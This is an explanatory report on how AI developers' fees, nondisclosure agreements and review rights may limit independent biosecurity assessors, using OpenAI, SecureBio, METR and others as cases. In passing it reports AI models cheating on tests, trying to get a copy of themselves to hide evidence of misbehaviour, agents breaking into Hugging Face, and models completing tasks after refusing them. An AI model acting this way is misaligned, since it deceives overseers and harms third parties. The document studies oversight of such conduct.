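Apollo's rule on grants is the most interesting contrast with SecureBio. Apollo charges developers more than SecureBio does, but it won't take their money for anything else, presumably because a fee buys a defined piece of work, while a grant is a favour the giver can repeat or withhold. The rule's wording might still allow Apollo to accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally separate from the company. That would be hard to justify given the rule's purpose, because the foundation's endowment consists of the company's shares.

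SecureBio's rules rely more heavily on disclosure, so it matters whether it discloses who funds its work. Its report on GPT-5.5, as posted on its newsletter, does not state who funded the work. Readers learned from Kaufman, who does not work on the AI team, that OpenAI had covered the costs. SecureBio's post summarising the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment does not mention funding either. The post links to a longer technical report, but SecureBio's disclosure promise applies to all public-facing reports, and many people will read only the summary.

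In fairness, SecureBio seems to have published its promise after both assessments, since the rules cite GPT-5.6 Sol as the latest example. It could fix the omission with one sentence saying who paid, ideally with a rough figure and the share of the AI team's budget it represents. By comparison, METR opened its report on the same model with a note on its independence and listed what OpenAI had provided.

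Little is public about what developers pay commercial firms such as Deloitte, Signature Science and Frontier Design Group, or about the rules these firms apply to conflicts of interest in this work. A large consultancy has many other clients, so it may depend less on any one developer than a small nonprofit does. But it may also hope to sell that developer other services, and a reader of a system card cannot tell which influence is stronger.

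### How money could bias a result without a contingent fee

Repeat business is the most obvious way payment could influence assessors. An assessor that expects more work from a client has a reason to phrase its doubts gently, even if nobody mentions the next contract. System cards and assessors' own reports allow a partial test of this, because they show who gets hired again. OpenAI engaged SecureBio again for GPT-5.6 Sol soon after the critical report on GPT-5.5, so criticism did not prevent repeat business in this case.

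One such case can't establish much, especially since few organisations could have replaced SecureBio. The record also lacks the fees, the share of each assessor's income that comes from each developer, and any offers that fell through. Gradual shifts in tone are even harder to detect. A proper test would compare paid and unpaid assessors' judgements of the same model outputs, similar to experiments researchers have run on paid inspectors in other industries.

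A developer's choice of assessor can distort the record even if every assessor is honest. Suppose one virologist thinks a good written plan for making a pathogen is alarming in itself, while another thinks laboratory skill is the real barrier and plans matter little. A developer that always hires the second will keep getting reassuring reports.

The public can see which assessors a developer chose but rarely learns which others the developer considered or rejected. The best available check is to compare several assessors' findings on the same model. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card includes outside biological evaluations by both SecureBio and CAISI, which does not depend on OpenAI's fees. The biological capability section of the GPT-5.6 card reports only SecureBio's. Comparisons like the one for GPT-5.5 would be more useful if developers arranged them every time and the assessors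 used some of the same tests.

Kaufman considers loss of access by far the most worrying route, because AI companies choose who may test their models and on what terms. It affects METR as much as a paid assessor. METR can turn down fees, but it cannot examine an unreleased model that a company declines to share, and after a falling-out it could also lose the free tokens it uses for other research. An assessor that criticises too sharply might get a shorter testing window next time, or only the safeguarded version of the model. Kaufman, who is not close to the AI team's work, has the impression that both restrictions are already common.

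Assessors' disclosures about their access give some evidence of whether developers retaliate. SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 models for a week, from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's content filters off, though the models still refused some requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had a railfree version. OpenAI therefore gave SecureBio deeper access after a critical report instead of retaliating. There is much less evidence about assessors that developers stop inviting. Their names disappear from the next system card, as they also do when a contract ends, a test becomes outdated or an assessor is too busy. Only the developer and the assessor know the reason, and the assessor may have agreed not to disclose it.

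## What do the contracts stop assessors from saying?

Before seeing an unreleased model, an assessor normally signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which bars it from revealing information it receives from the developer. Most developers keep the wording of these agreements private. OpenAI is a partial exception, because in November 2025 it published excerpts from its agreements in an appendix to its post on external testing.

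### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an individual assessor may have signed something different. The excerpts also seem to come from at least two contract forms. Two passages concern a "Supplier" who performs "Services" for OpenAI, while another concerns a "Researcher" and uses "Proprietary Information" where the supplier passages use "Confidential Information". OpenAI does not say who signs which form, though paid firms may sign the supplier contract and unpaid groups the researcher agreement. This matters because the researcher agreement leaves an assessor noticeably freer.

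The supplier contract begins by defining confidential information very broadly. The definition covers anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research while doing the job, as well as the assessor's own "Work Product", which presumably means its results, notes and reports. If a virologist at the firm writes a memo on how the model handled her questions, the memo is confidential as soon as she writes it, even if OpenAI told her nothing.

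The assessor must keep information in strict confidence and may use it only for its work for OpenAI, with the usual exceptions for information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that it properly received from someone else. On a strict reading, an assessor that found a new way past OpenAI's filters could not test the same method on a competitor's model for a fee without asking OpenAI first.

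The agreement makes its other terms confidential as well as the fee, so a reader of an assessor's report may be unable to learn whether OpenAI had a veto over it unless OpenAI lets the assessor say so. The definition of confidential information also lists OpenAI's "suppliers" among the protected subjects, and the assessor is a supplier.

The contract still lets the assessor use its work for research, academic publication, or scientific and educational purposes, as long as the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information without advance written permission. The assessor must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before any publication or disclosure. According to the excerpt, either the assessor "retains" the right to use its work in these ways or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which suggests that OpenAI owns the assessor's results under some contracts.

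Approval is the most restrictive of these conditions. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit the review to those grounds, set a deadline, or cover what happens if OpenAI never replies. An assessor with an urgent finding could lose its chance to influence a launch because the review was slow. Unpublished parts of the contract may deal with this.

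The non-commercial limit lets a nonprofit write a paper, but it would stop a consultancy from selling its findings to an investor or insurer. The permitted purposes also don't include giving an interview or publicly urging the company to delay a release, which a worried assessor might want to do. A lawyer could argue that a public warning is educational, but few small organisations would want to test that argument in court against OpenAI.

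Both forms relax the rules once a model is public, but the researcher agreement relaxes them further. Under the supplier contract, anything the assessor produced with a non-public model is confidential. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. After release, this restriction ends, but the assessor still needs written approval to publish. The researcher agreement also drops the approval requirement, provided that the information appears in noncommercial research and comes from the publicly available version.

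OpenAI itself describes stricter terms. In its survey response, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI says assessors may publish without approval if they evaluate the deployed model independently. It says results from before deployment remain under a nondisclosure agreement and require approval. OpenAI gave the institute almost the same answer in July 2025.

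The rule in the researcher agreement depends on which version the assessor tested, whereas the rule in OpenAI's survey answer depends on when the testing took place. The two rules conflict for an assessor that tested the final version a week before launch. A cautious assessor would follow the stricter rule, whatever its contract says.

Only the researcher agreement's confidentiality duties expire. They end two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The design of a safety filter easily meets that definition, while a poor result on a biology test fits it less well. A company could still argue that competitors would learn something from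 the result, so an assessor would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit by disclosing it.

These clauses appear to conflict with SecureBio's principle that companies have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio signed the supplier wording, OpenAI had that authority. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or its principle may describe how it expects developers to behave. If the terms are confidential, SecureBio may need OpenAI's permission to clarify this. METR, by contrast, told its readers that OpenAI had the right to block some of its conclusions.

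### How the clauses would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July, the date on OpenAI's system card. Suppose an assessor finished testing the final version and a version without guardrails on 15 June. The table shows what the assessor could publish under each form of contract, based only on the published wording.

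| Date | Supplier contract | Researcher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026, testing ends | Nothing without written approval | Nothing without written approval |
| 26 June 2026, selected organisations get access | Nothing without written approval | Nothing without written approval |
| 9 July 2026, public release | Still nothing from the engagement without written approval | Results from the released version, in noncommercial research |
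| 15 June 2028, two years after testing | No expiry in the published clauses | Everything except trade secrets |

The preview on 26 June changed almost nothing for the assessor, because it was open to a group of chosen organisations rather than the general public. The assessor could now mention that the model existed, since OpenAI had announced it, but still could not reveal its findings, and perhaps not even that it had tested the model.

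The release on 9 July helps only with the version OpenAI released. Assessors often test early snapshots, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates of GPT-5.5. Snapshots that differ from the launched model never become public, and neither does the railfree version, so results from them stay confidential under both forms.

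The assessor could repeat its tests on the public model after 9 July and, as OpenAI accepts, publish those results without approval. For biology, however, those results are often the least useful. On SecureBio's DNA-screening task, the informative score came from the railfree version, and a rerun on the public model would probably have produced only another refusal. SecureBio did publish the railfree result, so OpenAI presumably approved it or had agreed to other terms.

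By June 2028 an assessor under the researcher agreement could publish its railfree scores without asking anyone. The confidentiality period runs separately for each piece of information, starting when OpenAI disclosed it, so the assessor would have to wait longer to publish something it learned in a later call. It is less clear when the period starts for answers the assessor elicited from the model. Details of the filters would probably remain confidential as trade secrets, and the assessor would still have its own reasons to withhold dangerous answers.

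OpenAI published the system card for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, about two months after Sol's release. A finding about Sol published in 2028, two years after the model's release, would interest historians and people who study how well the tests predict harm, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model.

### What other developers have disclosed

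No other large developer seems to have published the wording of its contracts with assessors. Outsiders know about the terms mostly from the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which companies tick boxes and add comments. The answers are self-reported and usually concern all outside testing, so they may not describe the terms for biology. They are also recent, and according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not answer the July 2025 survey.

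The recorded terms for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, let evaluators publish their work after Anthropic has reviewed and possibly redacted it, and Anthropic wrote its own summary of their key findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the same publication terms for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither record shows what grounds Anthropic accepts for a redaction, or whether it can refuse publication altogether. The only outside tester the Future of Life Institute lists for Opus 4.7 is UK AISI, a government body that probably has more bargaining power than a small nonprofit. No public source shows what Deloitte, Signature Science or Frontier Design Group agreed to when they worked on Anthropic's biology tests.

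Google DeepMind discloses less about its testers' freedom to publish. It told the Future of Life Institute that, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it provides its own high-level summaries of outside findings and has the final say over what appears in its model cards and technical reports. It did not indicate that testers may publish independently. Its contracts may still allow it, but testers' findings seem to reach the public mainly in Google DeepMind's words.

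Google DeepMind previously gave the public even less information. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those organisations chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data, then Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The company has since named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so readers can at least ask them what they found.

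Meta has named its biology contractors but has not disclosed their publication terms. For Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, it told the Future of Life Institute that it engaged Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design for work on biodefence and biosecurity. They helped model threats, design experiments, and interpret and validate results. Much of that work is closer to advising Meta than to checking it. The institute lists the testers' freedom to publish as unspecified, along with their financial and commercial independence.

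xAI's answers have changed with each edition. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Later that year it reported that it had commissioned some for Grok 4, without naming anyone. It said that evaluators could publish after company review or possible redaction, and that it had given them a helpful-only model for more than five weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is longer access than OpenAI reported. In the July 2026 index there is no testing information from xAI's system card for Grok 4.1, and no survey answer from the company. An unnamed assessor with generous terms and no published report is of little use to a reader, who cannot even confirm that the testing took place.

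The most liberal terms on record came from Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish without approval after release, and that it had committed in advance to reproducing an independently written report without redactions. No American developer's recorded answers include that last commitment. But Zhipu AI preferred not to name the organisations it had in mind, and by 2026 it reported commissioning no outside testing for its latest model.

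#### Prize programmes

Developers also pay individuals to attack their biological safeguards, and ask them for more secrecy than they ask of many assessors. Between April and June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that got past the safeguards on all five of OpenAI's biology questions. The programme's NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in a similar programme, whose participants may reveal only that it exists and that they took part.

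There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. It is a clear information hazard, because anyone who reads it can use it. But the NDA in OpenAI's programme also covers facts that would not help an attacker, such as how many people tried and how long the best of them took. Google's vulnerability programme for its AI products, which is not specific to biology, lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw but expects them to give notice. The Future of Life Institute describes all three programmes.

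People who report security flaws to OpenAI without an assessor contract also face limits. They must keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises disclosure, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness. In exchange, OpenAI promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. The Stanford reviewers found it unclear whether that promise covers flaws in a model's behaviour, the kind a biologist would find.

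### The FrontierMath contract

Confidential terms can also hide who paid for a test. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a mathematics test announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its very hard problems, which were meant to measure how well AI models reason. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2%. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

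After outsiders began asking questions in January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing both the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Some of the mathematicians knew that an AI company was funding the work, but Epoch had not told them systematically and had not named the company.

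Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch began creating a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check for itself whether access had made a difference.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. But the secrecy harmed readers, who saw an impressive score on what looked like an outsider's test and had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the answers. Epoch could not have warned them without breaching its contract. The secrecy also harmed the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined to write problems for OpenAI or asked for more money had they known.

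The same thing could happen with a biology test. SecureBio keeps the answers to its private sets, but an assessor with less experience or a weaker bargaining position might give its answers to the developer, agree to keep the arrangement secret, and regret both.

Disclosure laws now make complete secrecy harder. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to summarise in a transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute lists similar provisions in New York and Illinois. But the duty falls on the developer, and the summary need not include who paid, who owned the questions or who had seen the answers.

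### What an NDA cannot forbid

OpenAI's researcher agreement allows disclosures required by law or by a court order, so an assessor could answer a subpoena. It would first have to make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The supplier excerpts contain no equivalent passage, but a private contract generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering a subpoena.

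This exception covers only disclosures that the law compels. An assessor that wants to volunteer a concern to a regulator has to rely on whistleblower law, which mostly protects employees.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to adopt a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company. It also forbids retaliation. The law defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the definition does not mention contractors. The omission looks deliberate, because SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk.

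Outside the definition, the provision seems to be written for people who work for the developer. On a very literal reading, the definition could include a virologist employed by an assessor, because she is an employee whose job is to assess risk, but I would be surprised if an assessor's lawyer told her to rely on that reading.

The gap is unfortunate because assessors are well placed to notice one kind of SB 53 violation. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an assessor would immediately recognize a system card that misdescribed her findings on biological weapons. The law would protect a developer's own safety researcher who reported the misstatement, but the assessor might have to check her NDA before reporting it.

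Two older federal rules are broader because they protect individuals whether or not they are employees. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act expressly includes contractors and consultants among the people companies should notify of this immunity. The act is less clear about whether the company could still sue for breach of contract.

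The other rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets. It bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation. The rule could help an assessor if a company had misled its investors about a model's safety. It would not help an assessor who was worried only that a model was dangerous, because selling a dangerous model is not in itself securities fraud.

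The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap. It covers independent contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers to public safety, and companies could not use a contract to waive those rights. As with SB 53, it is not obvious how the bill would treat employees of a firm that is itself the contractor, as assessors' staff usually are.

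Developers' own policies go further than California's law. In the 2026 survey, three developers told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing policies protect contractors from retaliation, as well as suppliers and vendors with access to company systems. These policies would plausibly cover an assessor testing an unreleased model. OpenAI chose the survey's broadest option for disclosures to outsiders, which covers regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. But it added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which is much narrower. A company can also rewrite its policy, and retaliation may be hard to see if it consists only of not inviting an assessor to test the next model.

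European law protects assessors more than American law does. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the act. A person who reports through the proper channels does not breach a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation, and she cannot sign these rights away. American rules mostly protect reports to officials, which would leave the public no better informed, while the directive also protects people who go public when the authorities have failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger.

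## How has developer review worked in practice?

OpenAI's contract clauses show what a developer may do to an assessor's report, but it is harder to find out what developers actually do, because the editing happens in private correspondence. The fullest record comes from METR, which attaches notes on independence to its reports about OpenAI's models. METR is not a biology assessor, but one of these reports partly covered OpenAI's biology tests.

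### METR's notes on independence

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day of the model's limited release. METR had worked under what it called a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood that these teams would check only for confidential material. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. It considers such checks reasonable because an assessor can accidentally reveal a trade secret.

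OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information went further than this understanding, and METR's main judgement about Sol rested partly on such information. METR had tried to measure the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, but the model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If those scores had alarmed METR, OpenAI could lawfully have stopped it from saying so publicly.

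OpenAI approved some unflattering material. METR reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR also described incidents it had learned about from OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The informal understanding seems to have held in this case.

METR had far less freedom in its first work for developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early access to GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under NDA. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

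In August 2025 METR published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in a LessWrong comment. They were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but they know from his list what kind of material OpenAI removed.

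A confidentiality check can still affect a safety question, as it did when METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments retraining gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI give clear criteria for grading a model "High". The criteria mattered because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions.

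OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR's draft discussed this response and mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI treats the contents of drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the passage about the differences. METR did so, disclosed the deletion in a footnote and kept its criticism of the missing criteria.

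In the clearest public example of a developer removing something from an outside review of its biology testing, OpenAI asked METR to cut a passage about how the company had responded to a request for clear safety criteria. The request was probably legitimate, since companies have good reasons to keep drafts private, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But readers trying to judge OpenAI's response would have wanted to see the passage. METR did publish its own count of the recommendations OpenAI had adopted, which was eight, while OpenAI reported nine.

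### Can SecureBio's rule and OpenAI's clause both hold?

SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable findings could be consistent with OpenAI's clause on written approval if SecureBio signed better terms than those in the excerpts OpenAI published.

OpenAI has accepted terms like SecureBio's rule at least once. In November 2026 it signed agreements for Apollo Research and three other organisations to assess its systems from inside the company. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

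These terms are weak evidence of what SecureBio's contract says. OpenAI accepted them two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before that promise, when OpenAI was under less pressure to agree to generous terms.

SecureBio may instead have been in METR's position, with a contract that gave OpenAI the final say and an understanding that OpenAI would not use it to hide bad news. The rule would then describe SecureBio's practice correctly but overstate its legal rights. This seems more likely, because METR took no fee and still had to accept OpenAI's right to block publication. The public documents don't settle the question. SecureBio does not quote a contract in its principles, and in its summary of the Sol assessment it claims autonomy over methods but does not say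 whether OpenAI reviewed the text.

SecureBio could probably clear this up. OpenAI let METR describe OpenAI's approval rights in a report on Sol, so it would be odd to forbid SecureBio from making the same disclosure about that model.

The rule also depends on the company's motive, a weakness that better contract terms would not fix. If OpenAI had asked SecureBio to redact the railfree model's score on the DNA-screening task, it could have said in good faith that results from a model it will never release are confidential, but a company embarrassed by the score could have given the same reason. SecureBio says whether redactions affect its conclusions. It also tries to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

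SecureBio's published results suggest that OpenAI did not use its review to protect its reputation. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts on BioTIER, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio wrote that a pre-release version suggested specific changes to a virus's proteins while acknowledging that the work could be dangerous. SecureBio quoted one of the model's partial refusals but replaced the hazardous words with bracketed labels, so readers can understand the finding without learning the answer.

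### Reviewing the developer's own redactions

In a different arrangement, Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with redactions but gave METR the full version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the redactions and the company's argument. In an earlier review of this kind, METR (2025) also drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence.

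SecureBio has done the same for biology, reviewing the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It calls the review the first of its kind, and Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists an article about it by SecureBio's Andrew Liu. The LessWrong critics of the Mythos 5.1 card held up this review as an example.

Such a review gives an outside opinion on whether the redacted parts of a report would change what readers conclude from it. But Anthropic still chooses what evidence to give reviewers beyond the report itself, and readers need to know whether it can also edit the review.

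### Disputes, cuts and delays

The public record contains no case of a developer blocking a biology assessor's report outright. The closest case to an open dispute involves David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, reports that a chatbot he was testing gave him details of a hypothetical attack that he had not asked for. Relman said the company added safeguards after his testing, but that they were insufficient.

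SFist does not name the company or the chatbot, so readers cannot compare Relman's view with the company's system card or find out whether the company has since fixed the problem. Relman complained about the company's response to his findings, and SFist reports no attempt to stop him from speaking.

There is more evidence about redactions in related kinds of testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed from the start to let the investigators disclose the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, though the two sides tried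 to agree on wording that would show readers where it had done so. METR used about $400,000 in free API credits for the investigation.

The report discloses many of the resulting cuts. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than a hundred extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but the company allowed them to quote only thirty publicly. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. A statement at the front says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

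OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had reported no such change of tone for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This influence did not require a request from OpenAI, and a list of redactions would not reveal it.

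METR accepted tighter terms for another project with Redwood that summer, a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

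The work on the monitoring system ended on 11 August, but the summary was not published until 22 October. METR's gpt-oss review also came out about eleven weeks after OpenAI released the model. The Hugging Face report appeared only ten days after the investigators' last visit. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the two longer delays was due to OpenAI's review. The monitoring test had found weaknesses that an attacker or a misbehaving agent might exploit, so it made sense to give OpenAI time to fix them. There was no such obvious reason to delay the gpt-oss review, although METR may have been busy.

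In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both companies had still sought strict control over publications as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. Another person, familiar with past dealings with the labs, told Reuters that information a company considers secret can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

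Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in the monitoring test, which they carried out before OpenAI made this statement.

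Anthropic's distinction between familiar and new evaluators could matter for biology because a new firm, which is the most likely to question assumptions that the company and its regular assessors share, would have the least freedom to publish its doubts. Anthropic may well need to teach a new firm what counts as confidential, however. Its first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, which has also done biosecurity work for Meta. When Reuters reported on the talks, the two companies had not yet settled how Faculty would report its findings.

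The agreements OpenAI signed in November covered alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they reveal little about biology. But they show that a developer can limit a report before anyone writes it. Apollo may use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can interview. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI, and its parent organisation has sued the company, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

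Pressure can also fall on the developer's own staff. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could make other employees more cautious with outside assessors. Assessors would then have less to report, even if the developer redacted nothing.

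### Why the lack of known blocked reports proves little

If a developer blocked an unfavourable biology report today, the public would probably not find out, because the results would stay confidential and the assessor might not be free to say that the developer had refused approval. The contractual ban on revealing OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a math benchmark, held until the company announced o3, and the public learned of the ban only afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

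Nobody publishes a full list of assessments, so outsiders cannot compare the published reports with the work assessors did. When a system card names an assessor that never publishes anything, the assessor may never have planned a report, may have been too busy to write one, or may have failed to get approval.

The assessors that disclose their terms are also unlikely to be typical. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can risk annoying a developer far more easily than a small company that sells biology tests to three or four developers.

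If developers routinely suppressed alarming biology reports, the practice would probably have leaked by now, because people involved in these negotiations talk to reporters and staff move between organisations. A single shelved report, known to a few virologists and a company's lawyers, could stay secret much more easily.

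## Do assessors' own reports say more than the developer's account?

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's assessments of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its system cards, and SecureBio published its own accounts of the same tests. SecureBio's accounts are more informative about where the safeguards failed, but OpenAI's card for Sol gives some figures that SecureBio's summary post leaves out.

### What SecureBio did with GPT-5.5

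SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's filters off. It tested the later version on four question sets and two sets of agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete work. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with both versions.

The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded and higher than that of any human expert who had taken the test. It scored 56.2% on a similar test of molecular biology methods, 64.7% on one about especially worrying human pathogens, and 53.2% on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

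Claims that a model beat "every expert" need some care, because SecureBio often gave each expert only part of a test. On World-Class Bio, one person outscored the model but answered only two questions. Refusals also make models hard to compare. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the full set, and it may have refused the harder ones.

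The agent results were less clear. ABC-Bench has three tasks, including programming a laboratory robot and getting past DNA-order screening. GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on this benchmark but set no records. It reasoned well about the biology and sometimes failed because of simple coding errors. The other set, ABLE, has nine tasks that involve using specialised biology software to design a protein for a purpose with both legitimate and harmful uses. GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

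The models mostly discussed concepts in conversation and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much they could help a novice, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from good advice on research direction. The later version gave one expert a research plan that largely matched a real follow-up study that had not yet been published. It also misread a scientific paper and defended its mistake until the expert pointed it out.

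### Refusals that still contained an answer

The most worrying finding is that GPT-5.5 sometimes helped with a task after refusing it. On some ABLE tasks it said it could not help and suggested a safer alternative, then worked through the alternative in enough detail to satisfy many of the criteria for the original request. On others it refused but kept using its tools, sometimes until it had finished the task. It fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at the DNA-screening task, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. SecureBio's scientists noticed the same pattern in some of their conversations.

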